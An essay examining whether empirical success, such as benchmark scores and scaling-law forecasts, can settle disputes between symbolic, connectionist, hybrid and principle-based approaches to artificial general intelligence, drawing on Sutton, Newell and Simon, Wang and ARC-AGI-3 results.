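# Whether Empirical Success Can Settle Disputes Between Rival Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence

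## The rival approaches and what they disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with general-purpose competence, as opposed to skill at a fixed set of tasks. There is no agreed exact definition, and the researchers who want to build AGI also disagree about which methods will produce it and whether anyone needs a theory of intelligence before starting. Whether a working system would end the argument depends on which question is in dispute, and researchers are not all disputing the same one.

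When the field of AI began in the 1950s, researchers set out to build "thinking machines" with the capacity of a human mind. Some early programs, such as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, aimed directly at generality but fell short. Over the 1970s and 1980s, most of the field turned to narrower work on a single domain or mental function. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel acknowledge that some colleagues welcome this change as a gain in rigour, but they judge that the accumulated theorems and experiments on narrow problems had not brought general-purpose systems clearly closer. They add that most AGI researchers do not expect to get such a system by combining special-purpose ones.

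The term "artificial general intelligence" came from a search for a book title. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Shane Legg, a former employee who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested the phrase when Goertzel asked friends for ideas. Goertzel learned only later that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 article on technology and its risks.

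A small community grew up around the label. About 40 people attended a first workshop in 2006, according to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online survey by the computer scientist Pei Wang (Wang 2007, last revised in February 2026). AGI-08, the first full conference, accepted 49 of 66 submitted papers and drew more than 130 people to Memphis in March 2008. The Artificial General Intelligence Society's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* followed in 2009. In their statement of aims, its editors say that the mainstream had turned to "domain-dependent and problem-specific solutions", so people still pursuing the original goal needed a new name for it. They invite symbolic, connectionist, evolutionary and robotic work. The members shared a complaint about the mainstream and a conviction that intelligence is one problem, but they never shared a method. In 2026 the conference organisers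 still promised, in the AGI Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference*, to "embrace different interpretations" of the term.

By then they had long since lost control of the word. Large companies had adopted it for their own work, and Wang complains that since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, many people take "AGI" and "large language model" to mean the same thing, unaware that "AGI" ever meant anything else.

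### The approaches

An approach here is a family of methods together with the assumptions about intelligence that motivate it. The families overlap, and many working systems use methods from more than one.

Symbolic AI manipulates explicit symbols by stated rules. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as modelling intelligence on thought, with logical inference as the main mechanism, whereas the rival connectionist tradition models intelligence on the brain's network of cells. The best-known example of symbolic AI is Cyc, whose builders have spent decades writing common sense down by hand in a formal language, as facts, rules of thumb, and ways of reasoning about everyday objects and events. They expected to need at least a million facts. The project is based on the assumption that general intelligence depends on such background knowledge and that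 people can state it.

Deep learning is the current, large-scale form of connectionism. Engineers train a neural network with many layers on data by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that govern its behaviour, in small steps that reduce its error. They do not write the rules by hand. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text and then usually gets further training in following instructions and solving tasks. Much of the progress has come from scaling, which means adding computation, data or parameters while keeping the method largely the same.

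In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. DeepMind's 2015 Atari player learned dozens of arcade games from only the screen pixels and the score. Like a language model, it was a deep network, but reinforcement learning centres on an agent acting in an environment, whereas a language model starts out as a predictor of text.

Designers of cognitive architectures start from a blueprint of a whole mind, which sets out parts such as memory, learning and planning and how they work together. Soar, which began with Newell, originally learned in only one way, by storing the result as a new rule when it got past an obstacle. Its later developers added reinforcement learning and separate memories for facts and for episodes. Florka, in *Competing Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, reads that history as evidence that designs built on one principle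 run into practical limits. This is a fair reading of Soar, but one case is not enough to support the general conclusion.

Wang's own system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), is the kind of single-principle design that Florka doubts. It starts from a working definition of intelligence, which sets a goal for the project rather than reporting how people use the word. Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. NARS therefore draws conclusions from limited evidence and can revise anything it holds as more evidence arrives. One logic is supposed to cover reasoning, learning and planning. Wang distinguishes five goals that go by the name "AI", and he does not require NARS to behave like a person.

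Some theorists start by asking what an ideal agent would do. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the standard example. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and gives a program of length $\ell$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler explanations count for more. It discards the programs that its experience contradicts, then picks the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it, but it can serve as a standard for cruder agents to approximate. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that a program's length depends on the machine chosen to run it, so what the agent counts as simple depends on that choice too.

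Neurosymbolic hybrids combine neural networks with explicit symbolic components. In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a neural network suggests points and lines to add to a diagram, and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them. People disagree about how much a system must combine the two to count as a hybrid. Bennett includes AlphaGo, the Go program that joined neural networks to a search through possible moves, and o3, an OpenAI language model that works through problems in steps. Under a definition this broad, deep learning shares the credit for many of its best-known successes with other approaches.

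### What "settling the dispute" could mean

A person who wants the dispute settled might be asking which method performs best, what intelligence is, or why a given method works. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others, as a result from September 2026 shows.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. People can solve all of the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the LLM GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test conditions and 99.9% when it could carry its internal reasoning from one turn to the next. With its reasoning carried over, and at its highest setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6, had scored 7.78% in July. By November, ARC Prize's *Results*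 listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

LLMs from the big laboratories clearly perform best on this test, by a margin that noise does not explain. One could object that neither NARS nor Soar appears among the systems listed between June and November, so the figures rank the entrants and not the approaches. But the builders of rival systems are free to try the games, and if the gap lasts long enough, it starts to look like evidence about the approaches too.

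The score does almost nothing to settle the second question, what intelligence is. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition, a test or a threshold, and that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. ARC Prize does define AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but it declined to call Astra AGI, saying that ARC Prize's games are closed and predictable in ways the world is not.

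Even that definition doesn't specify how to measure efficiency. Astra is more efficient than people when measured in actions, but probably less efficient when measured in money. The high-scoring runs cost upwards of $17,000 each, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game attempted and estimated that the electricity a brain would use on a game costs a fraction of a cent. Someone who shares Wang's view that intelligence means coping with scarce resources will care a good deal about those costs, but someone who wants the games solved may not care at all. More runs of the benchmark would not settle that disagreement.

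Astra's success is also open to rival explanations. In its notes, Astra turned each game into a compact symbolic model, written in an algebraic shorthand that it made up as it went. The model covered where the objects were, how they interacted, and which moves to make in which order. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games. Supporters of deep learning can say that a trained network came up with symbolic modelling without anyone designing it in, while supporters of symbolic AI can say that the network got good at unfamiliar problems once it started using symbols. ARC Prize's evidence fits both explanations. The reasoning state that Astra carries between turns would help to choose between them, but the testers can't see it.

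Bennett predicted in a 2025 survey that scaled-up systems like GPT-4 would always struggle with novelty. ARC-AGI-3 consists of novel tasks, so Astra's success on it seems to refute the prediction. But Bennett already classified o3 as a hybrid and could classify Astra as one too, in which case its success would support hybrids and leave the prediction standing.

Full access to the network would not by itself clear the matter up. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about explaining neural networks and note that an experimenter can record every parameter and every step of training. They still concede that no unified framework explains why or how trained networks perform as they do, and that engineers found their training methods largely by trial and error. They attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the training process.

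### Borrowed terms and three positions

Philosophers of science call one of these difficulties underdetermination, which occurs when the evidence fits more than one theory equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We know that the shopper did not buy six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Underdetermination may be transient, lasting until better evidence turns up, or permanent, if no possible evidence could resolve it. The choice between the two stories about Astra's notes is underdetermined at least in the transient sense.

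In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn used the term "incommensurability" for the lack of shared standards between rival schools. Such schools disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving one, and they may use the same word for different things, so each can succeed by its own standards. Wang comes close to saying this about AI in the course notes *Objective and Strategy*, which list as a common mistake the idea that the different understandings of intelligence are different paths toward one goal.

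A research programme is a long-running line of work whose members keep certain core assumptions and revise the hypotheses around them. Imre Lakatos called a programme progressive when its revisions predict new facts and at least some of the predictions come true, and degenerating when the revisions only explain away old failures (*Imre Lakatos*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). Astronomy has examples of both kinds of revision. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, defenders of the theory proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be, which led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. The two proposals looked equally reasonable at the time, which suggests that it is hard to tell a progressive programme from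 a degenerating one while the work is still going on.

People tend to take one of three positions on whether empirical success can settle the dispute between rival approaches to AGI. Some hold that the approach whose systems perform best has won, whatever critics think of its foundations. Others hold that conceptual foundations must come first because, as Wang and Goertzel put it, it is "rarely possible to correct a theoretical mistake by a technical remedy". A third group holds that theory can follow success, as thermodynamics followed the steam engine, a precedent that Simon and colleagues cite for deep learning.

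## The case that results decide

The classic statement of the view that results decide is Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They call computer science an empirical discipline and write that "each new program that is built is an experiment", whose behaviour gives part of the answer to a question about nature. Experimenters can also examine a program's workings to see why it behaved as it did, so they can often learn a lot from one trial, and they don't have to build a hundred copies of a theorem prover to discover that its search becomes unmanageably large.

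Newell and Simon held their own approach to this standard. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols into expressions and has processes for creating, changing and destroying those expressions. Their hypothesis was that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", and they said explicitly that this was an empirical generalisation that could turn out false. Researchers could show that symbols are sufficient by building programs that do tasks requiring intelligence, and that they are necessary by studying whether people also think by manipulating symbols. Newell and Simon also took the lack of any comparably specific rival account of intelligent behaviour as evidence for their hypothesis, though they would lose that evidence if a rival approach produced a working system.

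The same lecture contains an empirical conclusion that turned out to be wrong. Chess programs of the time sometimes searched a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon concluded that brute-force search looked much less promising as a route to good chess than it once had, and they called this an important empirical finding. They thought a master-level program might instead need to store about 50,000 patterns. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Newell and Simon had found only how far search would go on the computers of the 1970s. They named computing power as one of two limits on future progress, but they thought the other, the supply of talented young researchers, was probably more important.

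Someone who believes that results decide can answer that results did correct the mistake. But the correction took 21 years, a long time for a researcher choosing what to work on.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly make this mistake. His two-page essay has become the standard text for people who think that scale matters more than insight.

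The argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Over the few years of a typical research project, however, the computing power available to a researcher stays roughly the same, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the task. Over a slightly longer period, vastly more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it overtake the ones that relied on human knowledge.

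Sutton supports this with four historical observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researchers. In the long run, the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search (trying out many possibilities) or learning.

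Sutton gives four cases. In chess, researchers who had tried to capture the special structure of the game lost to deep search on purpose-built hardware. He recalls that they were not good losers, and said that brute force was not a general strategy and that people don't play chess that way. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and most of that effort became irrelevant once others combined large-scale search with a value function (an estimate of how well a position will turn out) that the program learned by playing against itself.

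In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, statistical models used to find the sequence of unseen states (here, speech sounds) most likely to have produced a recording. The statistical methods won. Decades later they were displaced by deep learning, which uses even less knowledge of speech and even more computation. In computer vision, researchers had designed programs to look for edges, simple solid shapes, or distinctive local features specified by hand. Deep networks outperformed these programs, most famously in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Those networks have little knowledge of images built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position.

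The cases are persuasive partly because both sides had mostly accepted the score. A chess program either wins or doesn't, and the errors in a transcript can be counted. The defeated chess researchers never disputed that Deep Blue had won, only what the win showed about intelligence.

Six years after the essay, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that on "the biggest question from the old days of AI" the weak methods "have just totally won". Newell and Simon used "weak methods" for the techniques a system uses when it doesn't know enough about a problem to avoid searching. One example is means-ends analysis, in which a program looks for differences between its current situation and its goal and picks actions that reduce them. Strong methods draw on knowledge of the particular problem. Sutton counts both search and learning as weak, and admits he had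 been rooting for them all along.

Sutton's chess case is good evidence against relying on hand-coded expertise, but not against using symbols. Deep Blue was a symbolic program that manipulated explicit representations of chess positions by stated rules. People often cite Sutton's essay as the story of how deep learning beat symbolic AI, but symbolic programs can also use weak methods. The General Problem Solver was a symbolic program that used means-ends analysis, which is a weak method, and Newell and Simon's second hypothesis was that symbol systems solve problems by searching.

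### Forecasts and scaling laws

A high score is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers can choose which tests to report, tune a system to a test, or accidentally train it on the answers. A forecast leaves less room for this, since the forecaster commits to a number before the result exists and can be shown to be wrong. An accurate forecast also suggests that the forecaster has found a real regularity, which a single score does not. The best forecasts in AI come from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

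Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models of different sizes and measured their loss. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. With a model of the best size for the budget and plenty of data, they found that loss falls with training compute $C$ as

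$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}, \qquad C_c \approx 3.1 \times 10^{8}\ \text{petaflop-days}.$$

A petaflop-day is a day's work for a machine doing $10^{15}$ operations a second. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 1 petaflop-day and is thinking of spending 1,000. The formula gives a loss of about 2.66 for the small model. For the large one,

$$L(1000) = L(1) \times 1000^{-0.050} \approx 2.66 \times 0.71 \approx 1.88.$$

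A loss of 2.66 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 7%, and a loss of 1.88 means about 15%. So a thousand times the compute roughly doubles that probability. Halving the loss would take about a million ($2^{20}$) times the compute.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a scaling law with an exponent of only 0.05 became influential because it holds over many orders of magnitude, so a laboratory can train small, cheap models to predict how an expensive one will perform.

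OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted some of GPT-4's results in advance. The team fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, they predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate. OpenAI also registered predictions of how often GPT-4 would write correct programs on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. The team left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

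The forecasts are impressive but limited. OpenAI chose which ones to publish and acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that a smooth curve for loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

The scaling laws themselves have needed revision. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues predicted that their own laws would break down. Under their recipe, training data grew so slowly that the forecast loss would eventually fall below what that amount of data could support. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but within two years DeepMind had used about 6,700 petaflop-days to train Gopher.

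By then the recipe had turned out to be wrong anyway. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models: with ten times the compute, make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They traced much of the difference to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a network makes as it trains, which normally shrinks on a schedule over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every run, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. Most of their models were also quite small. The new law was

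$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the law in a way that could have refuted it. The law implied that Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too big for the compute used to train it. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. In Lakatos's terms, the revision was progressive because it predicted a new fact that turned out to be true.

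Researchers are still revising the formula. The Chinchilla law describes models trained on plentiful data without repetition, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists later versions that give less weight to repeated text. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show that the Chinchilla law is inaccurate for models that have far too little or far too much data for their size. It treats model size and data as contributing independently, but increasing both together helps more than their separate effects would suggest. Their law adds the Chinchilla formula's model-size and data terms, raises the sum to a power $k$, and then adds $E$. Setting $k = 1$ gives the Chinchilla law.

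When they predicted the largest runs in their own experiments, the average error fell from 5.17% to 0.70%, though on another group's data it only fell from 2.46% to 2.31%. But at the scale of the biggest models, the two laws' recommended ratios of data to model size differ by a factor of 100. Two formulas can therefore make similar predictions about completed runs and still lead to very different choices for the next one.

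The track record of scaling laws is good but imperfect. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that the original promise of predictable performance at large scale "proved difficult to keep", although with careful tuning the laws hold even for models with a few million parameters. I would still rate this record above any benchmark score as evidence for deep learning. But a scaling law only forecasts how a bigger neural network will compare with a smaller one, not how NARS or Soar will perform. An investor can use it to predict that a larger network will do better, but not to rule out that a different approach would improve results more.

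### Using whatever works

Some researchers think results matter so much that arguing over approaches is a waste of time. In *Scientific American*'s "Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?", a 2025 feature reprinted from *Nature*, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling calls the debate over which view is right a distraction. "I'm a magpie," she says. "I'll do anything that makes my robots better."

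Kaelbling thinks Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics was almost surely a bad idea, but she will use symbols where they help. Her former student Jiayuan Mao built a system that answers questions about a scene, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network recognises the objects, and a symbolic program reasons about how they are related. Mao says a purely neural system needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

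Those numbers are consistent with Sutton's view that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but he told *Nature* that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Mao's result can't settle Sutton's disagreement with Kaelbling, because they are judging over different periods. Needing 90% less data is a strong reason to use symbols if a robot has to work this year and examples are hard to collect, but it may not matter if the aim is AGI and data keeps getting easier to collect.

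Pragmatism is good advice when the options already work well enough to compare, but it gives less guidance when they have not produced much yet. In 1976, someone who chose methods by their results would have passed over brute-force chess, and would have been right to do so for quite some time.

### Objections to the lesson

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). His main complaint was that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People design the convolutional front end that lets a vision network recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. They also choose the rest of the architecture and the training regime, collect the examples and write the labels. Brooks mentions a network that misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red.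 Engineers could fix this by building in a way to recognise colours under different lighting, or by assembling a huge training set from which the network could learn to do so. Brooks argues that the second option builds in human knowledge just as much as the first, and he calls it "sleight of hand" to pretend otherwise.

He also argued that the approach was becoming impractical because training already cost more than universities could afford, progress in chips was slowing, and a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a brain needs 20. This argument looks much weaker now, because laboratories went on to train far larger models, which can do things no system could do in 2019. He was right about universities, most of which can't afford to compete.

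The point about ingenuity has held up much better, and the scaling literature supports it. Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same amount of training compute, so the improvement came from people working out how to use it. Sutton's reply is that knowing how to train a network is different from knowing about chess or speech. He wants researchers to build in methods of discovery rather than the discoveries themselves. That seems to me a fair answer for architectures and learning rates, but it works less well for training sets and labels, which contain much of what people know about the task.

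Even Deep Blue relied more on human chess knowledge than Sutton suggests. In notes on the essay, the writer Michael Nielsen points out that the program judged positions using roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. One rule set the value of a rook blocked by a pawn that might soon capture something, and Deep Blue's developers reported that this rule was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone, which fits Sutton's prediction about the long run. But Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, and he complains that nobody can tell from a claim about what works "ultimately" whether to wait five years or a hundred.

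Sutton chose prominent cases and says so, which is reasonable in a short essay, but they are not a fair sample. Nielsen notes that nobody uses deep learning to make an operating system or a pocket calculator, and that better algorithms have done more than faster chips for factoring large whole numbers. He thinks the objection that these aren't AI problems holds by definition, since people tend to reserve the name "AI" for problems that conventional programming handles badly. A language model can now write conventional programs, but a calculator it writes will still work by explicit rules.

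In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a different complaint about selection. He argued that Sutton's examples were closed-ended tasks, such as games and object classification, whereas common sense is open-ended. This was a strong objection at the time, but three years later GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning about everyday events. Nobody had written down the facts of daily life for GPT-4, as Cyc's builders had for Cyc. One multiple-choice test doesn't cover all of common sense, but general methods have now succeeded at more than games and classification.

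Whether language models count as a win for general methods depends on what a general method is. Newell and Simon described search as a weak method, meaning one that needs little knowledge of the specific problem, two decades before Deep Blue won, so Sutton did not redefine general methods to fit that result. But their list of weak methods did not include learning from huge data sets. Sutton's own test in 2019 was whether a method keeps improving as computation grows, which people usually find out by seeing which method wins.

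Language models illustrate this problem. In the Patel interview, Sutton, who thinks they are the wrong starting point for AGI, called it "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the bitter lesson at all. They use enormous amounts of computation, but also a great deal of human knowledge in the form of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and says that this would be another instance of the lesson. But if language models stay ahead, their supporters will say that this confirms the lesson too, because learning at scale won. A principle that either outcome would confirm can't help anyone choose between the two approaches. To make it testable, Sutton would have to say beforehand how much human-written data a method may use and still count as general.

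A general method need not produce a general system. Patel gave the example of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, whose developers used one method for many games but had to train a separate player for each. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson in full but still argues that researchers should build specialised systems, because a system can specialise in a domain without anyone hand-coding knowledge of it. The lesson is about how to build AI, so people who accept it can still disagree about whether AGI is the right thing to build.

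Sutton claims less for the lesson than many of his followers do. When Patel asked whether it would still apply after AGI, he replied that it was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next 70 years. This is consistent with his remark to *Nature* the same year that the lesson still applies to today's AI. He explained the lesson by the fact that computation keeps getting cheaper, so it should weaken if that stops. Nielsen, who described himself as a non-expert, guessed that the cost of computation might still fall by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades.

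## The case that conceptual foundations come first

Newell and Simon regarded every new program as an experiment. Wang (2012) disagrees in a footnote to *Theories of Artificial Intelligence*, the closing chapter of Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*. Computer scientists do test their systems, he writes, but their theories are mainly about how to build and use computers. An astronomer can start by observing planets, but someone who wants to build an intelligent machine has no such machine to observe and must first decide in which respects it should resemble a human mind.

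Wang gives the fullest version of the argument in his 2019 journal article *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. He starts by contrasting working definitions with dictionary definitions. He thinks it is easy to give a dictionary definition of "AI" as whatever AI researchers have been doing. That definition is good enough for a conference reviewer deciding whether a paper is in scope, but it would be useless as a project's goal.

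Wang then argues that every project has a working definition. Some researchers choose theirs carefully and state it, while others, including those who think defining AI is a waste of time, reveal theirs through the problems they pick and the tests they use. A team that spends five years raising its score on a set of exam questions is treating intelligence as the ability to answer such questions, even if no one on the team would say so.

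The definition separates the features of the human mind that a machine has to reproduce from those its designers can ignore. It also determines what they will count as progress. In NARS, its influence reaches down to how the system stores a belief. Wang wants a system that can take in new evidence about anything at any time, so it has to keep track of how much evidence it already has. If $w$ pieces of evidence bear on a belief and $w^{+}$ of them support it, NARS gives the belief a frequency and a confidence:

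$$f = \frac{w^{+}}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w + k},$$

where $k$ is a constant, usually 1. After four black ravens, "ravens are black" has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.8. After 99 black ravens the frequency is still 1, but the confidence is 0.99. A white raven would then lower the frequency only to 0.99, whereas after four ravens it would have lowered it to 0.8. A designer who expected to have all the relevant data from the start would not need the confidence value.

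Wang concludes that if the definition has this much influence, engineers cannot make up for a bad one. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of measuring intelligence with a fixed set of problems. Once people know the problems, somebody can build a program that does well on them and can do nothing else. Better engineering will raise its score without improving its ability to learn. A project can also run into problems if it bases some design decisions on one definition of intelligence and some on another. If the two definitions are incompatible, Wang says, no technical solution will help.

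Wang and Goertzel say a good theory can give an engineer objectives, reasons for the project's assumptions, a roadmap with milestones, and a way to evaluate the result and compare it with others. They accept that some AGI researchers put building before theory, and that a theory can be stated in words, without formulas. But they think even the most practical builder relies on some idea of what intelligence is, and that any mistake in that idea will eventually show up in the system.

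It isn't obvious what such a mistake would be. Wang himself says in the 2019 article that no working definition of AI is wrong, because each has theoretical and practical value. A project can still fail because its definition doesn't match what the researchers wanted, as when they hope for a flexible mind but end up optimising for an exam. They can fix this by changing the definition, and disappointing results often persuade them to. Wang's argument shows that the fix has to be conceptual, but not that anyone could have found it before the results came in.

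Wang largely accepts a related objection, that sciences often define their terms late. Physics, chemistry and biology acquired their boundaries gradually, he says, and AI researchers can't stop work until they all accept one definition. He asks only that each project be clear about its own definition. Early geneticists, for example, did not know what genes were made of, but they knew that genes had to explain patterns of inheritance. Wang thinks AI lacks even this much agreement, whereas competing schools in other sciences at least agree on the problems. Kuhn, whom he cites here, thought that rival schools often disagree about the problems too, so AI may be less unusual than Wang suggests.

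### Five definitions and one agent

Wang sorts working definitions into five kinds, according to how a computer must resemble a person. He describes any system over a period of time by its percepts (inputs) $P = \langle p_0, \ldots, p_t \rangle$, its internal states $S = \langle s_0, \ldots, s_t \rangle$, and its actions $A = \langle a_0, \ldots, a_t \rangle$. In the table, $C$ stands for the computer, $H$ for the human, and $\approx$ for "is similar to".

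| Kind of definition | What has to be similar | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The whole process, inside and out, as in a brain simulation | $P_C \approx P_H,\ S_C \approx S_H,\ A_C \approx A_H$ |
| Behaviour | The inputs and outputs, as in the Turing test | $P_C \approx P_H,\ A_C \approx A_H$ |
| Capability | The solutions to particular problems | $p^C_i \approx p^H_j,\ a^C_i \approx a^H_j$ for some moments $i$ and $j$ |
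| Function | The way a single input leads to an output, as in planning or perception | $a^C_i = f_C(p^C_i),\ a^H_j = f_H(p^H_j),\ f_C \approx f_H$ |
| Principle | The way a whole history of experience leads to behaviour | $A_C = F_C(P_C),\ A_H = F_H(P_H),\ F_C \approx F_H$ |

A function takes one problem and returns one solution, so a team can build it in isolation. A principle looks similar on paper but covers the system's entire history, so two systems can follow the same principle and behave quite differently because they have had different experiences. Wang prefers to define intelligence by principle, so he doesn't expect an intelligent machine to act like a person.

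Wang sees difficulties with all five ways of defining intelligence. Defining it by brain structure is like defining flight as flying the way birds do. Defining it by human behaviour has a similar problem, and Turing offered his imitation game as a sufficient but not necessary sign of thinking. Anyone who defines it by capability has to say which problems require intelligence. If the answer is "the ones only people can solve", each problem drops off the list as soon as a program solves it. Defining it by function encourages separate teams to build parts that don't fit together. Many researchers doubt that any single principle could explain something as varied as intelligence. Wang concedes that most people will remain unconvinced until a system built from such a principle is widely accepted as intelligent.

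GPT-6 Astra's play in the ARC-AGI-3 games illustrates how much the choice matters. It plays as an LLM agent, meaning the language model selects an action, receives the result, and then selects another.

Astra is not intelligent by a structural definition, because its designers did not set out to copy the brain. Wang excludes artificial neural networks from the structural category because they are only inspired by the brain.

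The evidence on whether AI systems behave like people is mixed. Wang's survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, gives ChatGPT as an example of the behavioural approach, and an LLM that has learned from human writing can converse like a person. But at its best Astra plays better than a typical person, needing fewer actions, so an observer could pick it out as the machine.

By a capability definition limited to these games, Astra passes easily, since it solves nearly all of them.

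Under a functional definition, the answer depends on the function. Astra can clearly plan, but whether it can learn is harder to judge. Textbooks usually describe learning as running an algorithm on training data to produce a model, and Astra's training fits that description. Wang thinks this is a restricted version of what people do, because people keep learning while they work. Astra takes notes during a game, but an LLM's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it.

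A definition by principle requires choosing a principle. Wang's requires a system to adapt while managing limited computing power and memory (being finite), accepting tasks its designers never anticipated (being open), and coping with deadlines and new tasks that arrive at any moment (working in real time). Astra worked out unfamiliar games without instructions, which counts in its favour. But the games wait for the player to move, so they don't test it under time pressure, and the best runs were expensive. At most, Astra partly meets Wang's definition.

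Making Astra even better at the games would strengthen the case that it is intelligent under the capability definition and weaken the case under the behavioural one. Wang means this sort of conflict when he says that progress toward one goal need not be progress toward another.

Wang argues that even a perfect brain simulation would not automatically produce human behaviour, which also depends on a human body and human experience. His own notation seems at first to imply that it would, because any system that meets the structural condition also meets the behavioural one, which is the same condition with the internal states left out. Partial progress on one condition carries over even less to the other. A half-accurate brain simulation might do nothing useful, and a chess program can beat every human player without resembling a brain.

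Many researchers expect the different approaches to come together. They compare themselves to the blind men in the parable, who each touch one part of an elephant and need only combine their reports to describe the whole animal. Wang prefers a poem by Su Shi about Mount Lu, which looks like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. The range and the cliff are views of the mountain rather than parts of it, so they can't be joined to make the whole. He argues that each definition is likewise a different abstraction from the whole human mind, that each requires its own design decisions, and that no single computer can satisfy every definition equally well.

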